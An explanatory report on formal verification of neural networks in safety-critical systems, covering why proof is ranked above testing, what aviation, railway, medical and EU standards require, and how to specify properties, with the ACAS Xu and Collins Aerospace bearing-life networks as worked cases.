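# Formal verification services for safety-critical machine learning: adoption barriers and limits of scale

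## What formal verification proves and why it is ranked above testing

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. The idea dates from the 1960s, and engineers have applied it mostly to hardware and software whose failure could kill people or cost a great deal of money. Railway signalling has long been one of its main uses. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of where the technique has succeeded, reports that more than 100 metro lines run a signalling system developed with the B-method, a way of deriving a program from its specification by proof.

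Developers of safety-critical machine learning now want similar assurance for components that learn their behaviour from data. Some firms and laboratories offer this as a service. A client supplies a trained model and a property, and the provider tries to prove that the model has that property. Such proofs exist for small neural networks that control a machine or classify an image, but they do not extend to large language models, the far bigger networks behind chatbots.

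### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a function f (here, the trained model), a set X of allowed inputs, and a property P. Verifying the model means proving that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. For a network that controls a car's brakes, X might be every combination of speed and distance with an obstacle less than ten metres ahead, and P might be that the braking command exceeds some minimum.

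A verifier is the software that attempts the proof. It either proves the property, refutes it by finding a counterexample (an allowed input for which the property fails), or stops without proving or refuting it.

A toy case shows all three. Suppose the property to verify is f(x) ≤ 0.5, where f(x) = x − x² and x is between 0 and 1. A crude verifier bounds the two terms separately. Since x is at most 1 and x² is at least 0, it concludes that f(x) is at most 1, which is correct but too loose to settle the property, so the result is "undecided". If the verifier splits the interval at 0.5 and 0.75 and bounds each piece the same way, it gets upper bounds of 0.5, 0.5 and about 0.44, which prove the property for infinitely many inputs at once. The stricter property f(x) ≤ 0.2499 is false, because x = 0.5 gives 0.25. All the inputs that violate it lie within 0.01 of 0.5, so twenty random tests would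 miss them all about two-thirds of the time.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. The crude verifier above is sound but incomplete, because it can answer "undecided," which leaves open whether the property is true. Soundness matters more, because an incomplete verifier is only less useful, while a proof from an unsound one can't be relied on. Even a complete verifier may take longer to reach an answer than anyone can wait.

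Testing runs f on chosen inputs and shows whether the property holds only for those inputs. In red-teaming, people or programs search for an input that breaks the system. Any such input refutes the property as firmly as a verifier's counterexample would, but how much a failed search shows depends on how good the searchers were. Statistical evaluation randomly samples inputs resembling those in real use and estimates how often the system fails. It can yield a probabilistic guarantee, a bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence, but only for that mix of inputs. A proof covers every input in X, including rare ones and those an attacker would choose.

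### How far testing can go

The case for ranking proof above testing rests largely on arithmetic. If a system fails with the same probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli used this model for flight-control programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is p ≈ 3/n. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability.

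For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials:

| Failure rate to be shown (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One copy on test | 1,000 copies on test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour as the figure for civil airliners. They also show that it is not excessive, because even at that rate 1,000 aircraft have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of service, and an aircraft carries many critical systems.

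Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it even odds of running another t hours without failure. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours, unless the observer already had strong grounds for confidence.

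Engineers have looked for ways around these numbers. One is to remove faults as testing finds them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from a real program and calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another is to have separate teams write several versions and let them vote. If three versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases.

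When the reliability target is less demanding, a well-designed test campaign may be all the buyer needs. For example, showing that an emergency shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a good simulator can supply. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

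A neural network can be tested faster than it runs in use. A network that handles ten inputs a second would need about 10¹⁴ failure-free trials to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. At a million evaluations a second, a fast computer could run them in three and a half years, and a hundred such computers in under two weeks. The obstacle is then obtaining 10¹⁴ independent inputs, in the proportions of real use, and knowing the right answer to each. Successive frames from a camera are far from independent. A retrained network is also a new program, so the trials have to start again.

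A proof that P holds for every x in X avoids the sampling problem, because no input from X can then violate P, whatever the mix of inputs. This advantage is logical, and nobody has measured it as a difference in accident rates. Butler and Finelli concede that experiments can compare formal verification with other methods only at low or moderate reliability. At higher levels, the choice rests on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment. Aviation, where certification relied mainly on testing and review, also has a very good record. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports no fatalities attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements in the two decades after the industry adopted its DO-178B standard in 1992. But verification was expensive, and some projects spent up to seven times as much on it as on other development work.

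### What the standards actually demand

Conventional engineering does put formal methods at the top of its scales, but the wording matters to anyone deciding whether a proof is compulsory.

Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, comes closest to mandating formal verification. Its highest assurance level, EAL7, is titled "Formally verified design and tested". A product at that level needs a formal model of its security policy, a formal specification of its functions and a formal presentation of its high-level design. It also needs complete independent testing, so proof does not replace testing. *Mind the Gap* (Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, 2010) found that version 3.1 of the standard never required a proof that the code conforms to the specification, and the component list in the 2022 edition contains no such requirement either. When the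 paper was written, three hardware devices and no software products had reached EAL6 or higher.

Aviation instead gives developers credit for using formal methods. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, applies only when a developer chooses to use them, and it allows the developer to replace some of the testing that DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, would otherwise require. The analysis must be sound, as *Relation to safety standards*, a guide from the analysis-tool vendor AbsInt, points out.

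Airbus has used this route on parts of the critical software in its A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. As Moy and Ledinot describe it, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, which states a condition on a function's inputs and the condition its outputs must then meet. Another step produces the function in C, and a theorem prover tries to show that the code satisfies the contract. This "unit proof" replaced unit testing and reduced the total effort, mainly because the proofs take little work to repeat after a change. Airbus still tests the integrated system, and it analyses the compiler's output to make sure that properties proved of the source code also hold for the compiled program.

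IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades functions from 1 to 4 by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 4 function in continuous control must fail less than once in 10⁸ hours. According to Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, another vendor's guide, the 2010 edition "highly recommends" formal proof at SIL 4, along with formal methods for specification and design, but does not require them. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) records that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at that level. According to the same history, British defence standard 00-55 did require formal specification and verification of safety-critical software in the 1990s, but a later issue pointed users to civil standards instead.

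In practice, a SIL 4 developer can still expect assessors to ask for evidence that a formal method was used to specify the safety function, because the checklist that CASS (2023) publishes for IEC 61508 assessors includes this evidence at SIL 4.

The railway standard EN 50128 likewise highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, according to *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021). Contracts that cite EN 50128 need checking because EN 50716 superseded it in November 2023. At least one national office, ÚNMS SR, set 30 October 2026 as the date for withdrawing its edition of EN 50128, according to *Railway Applications* (2024).

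A "highly recommended" grade does not rank proof above every other technique. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), by developers who favour formal methods, acknowledges that the railway and industrial standards give the same grade to many techniques that are not formal. IEC 61508 even highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard elsewhere concedes such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. So only Common Criteria requires formal methods at its top level, while the other standards credit them or list them among the preferred options.

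### What a proof depends on

A proof's guarantee depends on the property, the model of the system and the tool. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce errors in proofs (a later section deals with faults in verifiers), but they were more worried about the model. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. If the proof assumes that a sensor reads between 0 and 200 and the sensor returns 250, the guarantee no longer applies. Bridge builders allow for such gaps by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require, but software has no obvious quantity to increase in the same way.

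Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, gives the example of a summer intern who uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. Her employer has then "used formal methods", as the standard recommends. But she may have written the requirements down wrongly, the shipped design may not be the one she checked, or the compiler may be faulty. Ladkin recommends asking exactly what was proved, about which artefact, and how that artefact connects to the code running on the processor. Buyers of verification services can ask providers the same questions.

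The easiest mistake to make when verifying a neural network is choosing the wrong property to prove. A common choice is local robustness, which means that the model's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. A pedestrian detector that outputs "clear road" for every picture is locally robust around every input at every distance, and a verifier can prove this almost instantly. Testing the detector on a hundred photographs of pedestrians would show that it is useless. A proof of a weak property can provide less assurance than a few hours of good testing, so a proof ranks above testing only when both address the same requirement.

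### Why machine learning breaks the usual practice

Conventional assurance assumes that people wrote the software to meet requirements. Under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that all code traces back to a requirement. Reviewers can read a function and compare it with its purpose. Test engineers measure which statements their tests execute, and an unexecuted statement points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

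None of this works well for a neural network. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical parameters that training has adjusted together, and no group of them is known to implement "stop for pedestrians". The code that runs the network is a short routine of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds, and it could be identical in a network that recognises pedestrians and one that recognises cats. A reviewer can therefore approve every line without learning what the network does. In a plain feed-forward network, one picture may execute every statement, so code coverage can reach 100% after the first test.

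This loss affects formal verification less than it affects review or coverage analysis. The claim "for every x in X, P holds of f(x)" is about the function as a whole, and a trained network with fixed parameters is a well-defined function. The difficulty is in specifying the property P. An Airbus engineer can write a contract for a routine that computes a control value from a few measured quantities. The contract for a camera network would have to define which pixel values make up an image of a pedestrian, and if anyone could write that definition, there would be little need to train a network. Under DO-333, developers who rely on proof are expected to show that their requirements specify an output for all input conditions. This may be possible for a network whose inputs are a few physical measurements. For perception networks, proofs have so far covered narrower properties such as local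 robustness, which don't establish whether the network's decision on the original input was right.

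## What regulators and standards require

As of December 2026, no major regulator or safety standard requires developers to formally prove how a neural network behaves. Some documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems or accept them as one kind of evidence, and some older standards do not cover neural networks. A contract or an agreed certification plan can still make a proof compulsory, so a client needs to know the status and wording of each document.

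### Aviation

The most detailed guidance comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), known as Concept Paper Issue 02, sets objectives for developers of systems that assist people or work under their supervision. For each objective, it describes the evidence EASA expects to accept, called an "anticipated means of compliance". The guidance is not law, but EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's comparison of the European and American approaches.

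EASA recommends testing whether the trained model meets its requirements (objective LM-10), plus an analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. For robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog (LM-13), it again expects test cases, including inputs from outside the intended operating conditions and inputs that an adversary might choose. It calls formal methods "promising" for robustness but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to search for adversarial inputs that developers could add to the training data, and such a search need not produce a proof.

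EASA's wording is stronger on conversion, such as when a team trains a network on large servers and then compresses it or changes its number format to fit a small flight computer. Under Objective IMP-06, EASA asks the developer to verify that such changes have not damaged the model's properties, and it expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary. But the same chapter also mentions a simpler check, running the same test data through both versions and comparing the results, so a developer who wants to avoid a proof could still argue that this check is enough.

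Secondary accounts can make these EASA objectives sound stricter than they are. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 paper on certifying neural networks, lists "requirements-based verification against a formal specification" among them, but the text of LM-10 mentions no formal specification.

Aviation standards assign each software or hardware item a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's decision to initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no level A or B items. Components that do contain such items therefore cannot currently be approved, even with an excellent proof.

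EASA is turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as its response to the EU AI Act. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, covering reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, which was open for comment until 12 August. Both were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September. In its outline of AI assurance for that meeting, EASA included verification, validation and robustness testing but did not mention formal proof.

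The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to start with individual applications of AI. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledged that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI, and that uncertainty about acceptable methods was a barrier to market. For now, developers agree with the FAA on evidence case by case, in a document called an issue paper.

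Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the issue paper for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where a fault would have only minor effects. It submitted a description of the network and its training, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved a means of compliance for the network. The verification evidence they describe consists of test results, so the precedent gives other applicants little reason to commission a proof.

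The FAA has not yet issued general policy on machine learning. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still recommended developing new standards and certification processes for AI.

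The standard that both regulators might adopt is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards cannot reliably support AI certification. The committee is now writing a standard to fill that gap, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft and now schedules it for 31 December 2026, with its supporting information to follow in June 2027.

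The first issue will cover only models up to level C that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. The committee calls its approach performance-based because it considers safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Statistical evidence fits that description more naturally than proof does.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about the draft and wants less emphasis on the development process and more on the deployed model. The FAA has identified six characteristics for which developers should set requirements and provide evidence. One is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. A verifier can bound this for a small network, so the FAA's approach may leave more scope for formal proof than a standard centred on process.

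### Road vehicles, process plants and medical devices

The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification that supplements existing standards such as ISO 26262, which covers vehicle electronics. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* lists it as one of three documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, along with the ISO/IEC 24029 series and ISO/IEC TR 5469, both discussed below. Because this is only a recommendation, a manufacturer can still justify using another technique.

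UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard does not prescribe a particular verification method. A developer can use a proof as evidence for part of the argument but does not have to, even if an assessor objects that the safety case rests on too few tests.

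The process industry has less guidance on neural networks. Its standard for safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong, is IEC 61511. Fink and colleagues point out that it does not consider neural networks for these systems. For CERN, where engineers have studied networks for tasks such as regulating cooling towers, they therefore take guidance on safety requirements from the newer AI documents. A plant operator can also keep the network in the ordinary control system and use a conventional safety system to override it.

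In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on measured performance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks manufacturers to validate a model on data independent of its training data, report results for relevant patient groups, and plan for monitoring after release. It does not ask for a formal proof. FDA guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer could add a proof to its submission, but a proof of local robustness would not replace clinical evidence that the diagnoses are correct.

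### Standards that apply across sectors

The second part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks is the closest thing to a standard for formal verification services. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness (ISO/IEC, 2023). These methods range from solvers that reason exactly to abstract interpretation, which trades some precision for speed. The document also recommends when to use them, from design to operation, and notes that they may complement other methods without settling every question.

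ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to carry out a formal assessment but does not require anyone to commission one. It can bind a supplier if a contract cites it. Such a contract should also name the network, the inputs and the property to be proved.

A third part, on statistical methods, was a draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft presents formal methods as a way to demonstrate robustness under "locally varying conditions" and statistical methods as a way to explore those conditions more widely. It requires developers to specify the disturbances a system must withstand, and to set and justify thresholds. It recommends statistical methods for checking whether a change of arithmetic during deployment has affected robustness. EASA expects methods such as formal verification to be necessary for much the same check, so a supplier following both documents may need both kinds of evidence.

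ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions and sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I fits existing functional-safety standards. Class II does not fit them fully, but developers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, developers cannot yet identify these properties and methods. As a technical report, the document contains no requirements. ISO/IEC has been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include some. Anyone citing TS 22440 in a contract should first check which parts have been published.

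### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors and is legally binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention formal verification.

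Harmonised standards are meant to turn these duties into requirements an engineer can check. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. Providers may choose another route but must then justify it themselves. If testing alone satisfies the standard on robustness, most providers will have no legal reason to buy a proof.

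Delays to these standards helped to delay the Act. As Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains, lawmakers postponed some duties partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

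- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use. They include safety components of critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity supply.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that fall under the safety laws in section A of Annex I.

The AI Act deals with aircraft separately, through aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA has proposed specifications meant to carry the Act's requirements into those rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 treats road vehicles similarly, through the laws that govern their approval. A supplier to either industry should therefore look first to that industry's own rules.

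National guidance already suggests what authorities may expect in documentation. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, includes robustness metrics, test methods and a section on certifying a model's robustness.

### How wording creates demand

The documents differ both in legal force and in how they treat proof:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of formal verification |
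| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance; Issue 03 proposed | An option for robustness; expected for checking conversion |
| FAA issue papers | Agreed project by project | No general requirement |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Not settled |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| UL 4600 | Published standard | Usable as evidence in a safety case |
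| IEC 61511 | Published standard | Absent for neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published standard | Method for using it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report; successor in preparation | Recommended for high-risk systems, not binding |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft issued January 2025 | Absent |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; high-risk duties postponed | Absent |

A recommendation to use formal verification creates little demand for it when the same document also accepts testing. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, tells developers to verify a model by "either a test-based or formal approach". A developer who already has a test set will normally choose testing, unless a proof is cheaper or a customer insists on one.

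Suppose a plant operator proves that a small network always shuts off a pump above a given pressure. An assessor working to IEC 61511 may find the proof convincing, but has no agreed way to credit it because the standard for doing so is missing. In aviation, the developer can negotiate an issue paper, but this takes time, and another regulator may not accept the result. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA fail to agree on a common process, duplicated certification work could make machine learning too expensive to use.

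Demand for formal verification can arise without a mandate, as it did at Airbus, where unit proofs replaced unit tests and reduced the total effort. EASA's guidance on machine learning offers no similar substitution, because EASA considers requirements-based testing of the integrated model "necessary" whatever the developer has proved earlier. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods could serve several of EASA's objectives. Even so, a developer still has to pay for both proofs and tests. A clause specifying which tests a proof may replace would probably create more demand than a stronger recommendation to use formal methods.

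### Should proof be mandatory for the highest-risk uses?

Supporters of a mandate can point out that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical functions, so a rule that accepts testing alone accepts too little evidence. *Characterisation of AI*, from the UK's nuclear regulator (ONR), also notes that testing may miss edge cases in poorly behaved models. A mandate would also give developers a reason to use small networks with precise requirements for critical functions, since those are the easiest to verify.

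*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues against relying on proof and proposes statistical certification for regulators instead. It argues that verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. It also objects that a verifier needs full access to the model's structure and weights.

These objections are weaker for some products than for others. NP-completeness describes the worst case and does not show that a particular network cannot be verified in practice. Fink and colleagues report that current tools have verified properties of networks with tens of thousands of units, well above the limit in *Bounding the Black Box*. Getting access to the weights is a serious obstacle for an outside auditor, but much less so for a manufacturer that trained its own model. The objection about scale still holds for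 much larger networks, which a verification mandate would effectively ban.

Some in the industry object to singling out neural networks. In a discussion reported in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one participant argues that developers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how they implemented it. This is reasonable where tests can measure behaviour well enough. At the highest assurance levels they cannot, and reviewing a neural network's code does not supply the missing evidence.

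A mandate could also produce proofs of weak properties, which add little assurance. Liu notes in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that developers often define the set of inputs to be verified by taking the range of each input separately. This set includes combinations that cannot occur in flight, and a counterexample among them is irrelevant to certification. A workable rule would have to specify the property and the operating conditions as well as the method.

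There is a stronger case for a narrower rule. A regulator could reasonably expect a proof, or an explanation of why the developer has not provided one, when a network takes a few measured quantities as input, its safety requirement is precise, and existing verifiers can handle the network. This rule would cover some controllers and exclude most camera-based systems. For now, EASA and the ED-324 committee have avoided the hardest version of the question by keeping machine learning out of levels A and B.

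## Choosing the component and writing the property to be proved

A client who commissions a proof has to choose which network to verify and what to prove about it, and a poor choice of either can make a correct proof useless.

### Which components are worth a proof

The best candidates have few inputs, each with a physical meaning such as a distance or a pressure. Engineers can then write the requirement in the same units as the sensor readings. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) recommends that aviation start with networks that are either simple or of low criticality. A simple network here has few sensor inputs, with known minimum and maximum values, which rules out images. Often a conventional solution already exists, and engineers use a network only to save memory or computing time. The conventional solution helps verification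 by showing what the network is supposed to do.

The network should also have a safety role that someone can state precisely. If a conventional interlock already prevents the harm, verifying the interlock is usually cheaper.

Finally, the network should be nearly finished. A proof applies to one set of parameters, so retraining or compressing the network means running the verifier again. The property can usually stay the same, so it makes sense to write it early and leave the full proof until late in development.

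### Defining the set of inputs

The simplest set of allowed inputs is a box, which gives each input its own range. A box includes impossible combinations of inputs, so Liu proposes excluding them with a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the recorded data. If high readings on one sensor always come with high readings on another, the hull leaves out most of the mismatched pairs. Current verifiers can handle convex hulls directly.

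A hull can enclose regions outside the true operating conditions (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, 2026). It also scales poorly as the number of inputs grows, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). It can leave out rare but valid conditions that nobody recorded, and the proof then doesn't cover them. A proof over a box covers every set inside it, so it is safer to try the box first and tighten it only if the verifier returns irrelevant counterexamples.

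### Kinds of property

**Local robustness** limits how a network's output may vary for inputs close to a given input x. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier, defines a network as δ-locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning that no component of x changes by more than δ. For numerical outputs, *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) uses a box of 5% around x and requires l(x) ≤ f(x′) ≤ u(x), where l and u are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs.

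Contracts should define "stability" and "robustness" because usage differs. In Cofer's aviation terminology, stability concerns small changes around training points, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions.

**Monotonicity** means that f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ is at least as large as x in the chosen inputs and equal to it in the rest. For example, a braking command should not weaken as an obstacle gets closer. The property compares two runs of the same network, so the verifier has to analyze two copies at once.

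An **if-then bound** states that if each input lies in a given range, the output lies between a and b. Such bounds resemble ordinary engineering requirements. They need no reference point, and one proof can cover a large region of inputs.

**Properties over the whole input space** apply everywhere the network may operate. Some are if-then bounds with the widest possible input ranges. Another is global robustness, which requires any two inputs within δ of each other to give outputs within ε of each other. It cannot require identical decisions, because a network that makes more than one decision must switch between them somewhere. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

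Any network with a constant output, such as a detector that always outputs "clear road", passes every robustness and monotonicity check. A client should therefore ask for at least one if-then property that such a network would fail.

### ACAS Xu: ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total.

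Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the angle to it (θ), its relative heading (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft (v_own and v_int). It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the one with the lowest score is selected.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks:

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
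| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 |
| φ2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Proved |
| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | 42 | Proved |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
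| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |

In words, φ3 means that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property is:

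If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict".

The formula covers far fewer cases than the sentence, so someone who reads only the sentence would greatly overestimate what the verifier proved. At those speeds the aircraft close the gap in under a second. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes an intruder whose course is slightly off head-on to one side but excludes one that is equally off to the other side, with a heading near −π. By volume, the formula covers about one forty-millionth of the input space that φ7 spans.

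The two false properties had different causes. The counterexample to φ8 was an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For φ2, the engineers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, and a provider should also budget time for correcting requirements. Proving every property would still not show that aircraft following the advice stay apart, a problem that a later section discusses.

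### Remaining useful life: the Collins Aerospace case

Collins Aerospace built a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last from a window of recent sensor measurements. The estimate helps ground staff plan maintenance. The company has published three versions of the network as a test problem for verifiers, with the following properties, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

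- Robustness: between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay within set limits.
- Monotonicity: inputs shift by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must move in the expected direction.
- If-then: for given input ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

A client should justify such percentages based on the equipment. A 5% change may be sensor noise, but a 40% change may mean the sensor is broken, in which case the right response could be an alarm rather than a steady estimate.

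Ideally, robustness and monotonicity would hold for every input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) proved these properties only in the neighbourhoods of points in the test dataset. They left it to future work to show how well these local proofs represent the global requirement.

The same network was the practical example in ForMuLA, a joint study that EASA and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. The study concluded that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that statistical methods can support these methods, for instance by checking data quality. It also concluded that the tools needed to become more scalable and more widely applicable, especially for models with many inputs. It recommended no particular tool. Because the example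 was a maintenance aid used on the ground, the study is stronger evidence that the process works than that it is ready for flight-critical functions.

### The specification problem for perception

Nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. In *Vehicle*, a paper on a specification language, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of clear correctness criteria makes their method hard to apply to computer vision. Researchers have therefore turned to properties they can express formally.

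A **pixel-distance ball** is the set of images made by changing each pixel value in one photograph by at most ε. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives all of them the same label as the original. One set of problems in the 2026 competition applies this to traffic-sign networks, with ε from 1 to 15 and three photographs per network. Such a proof covers faint noise and some deliberate attacks, but many everyday changes fall outside the ball. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some values by 255, though a person would hardly notice.

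The network's label for the original image may also be wrong. Two image classifiers in the same competition label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within the ball, so it accounts for wrong labels on the test images but not on others. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, argues that the usual benchmarks are biased towards a narrow class of problems far from what industrial users need.

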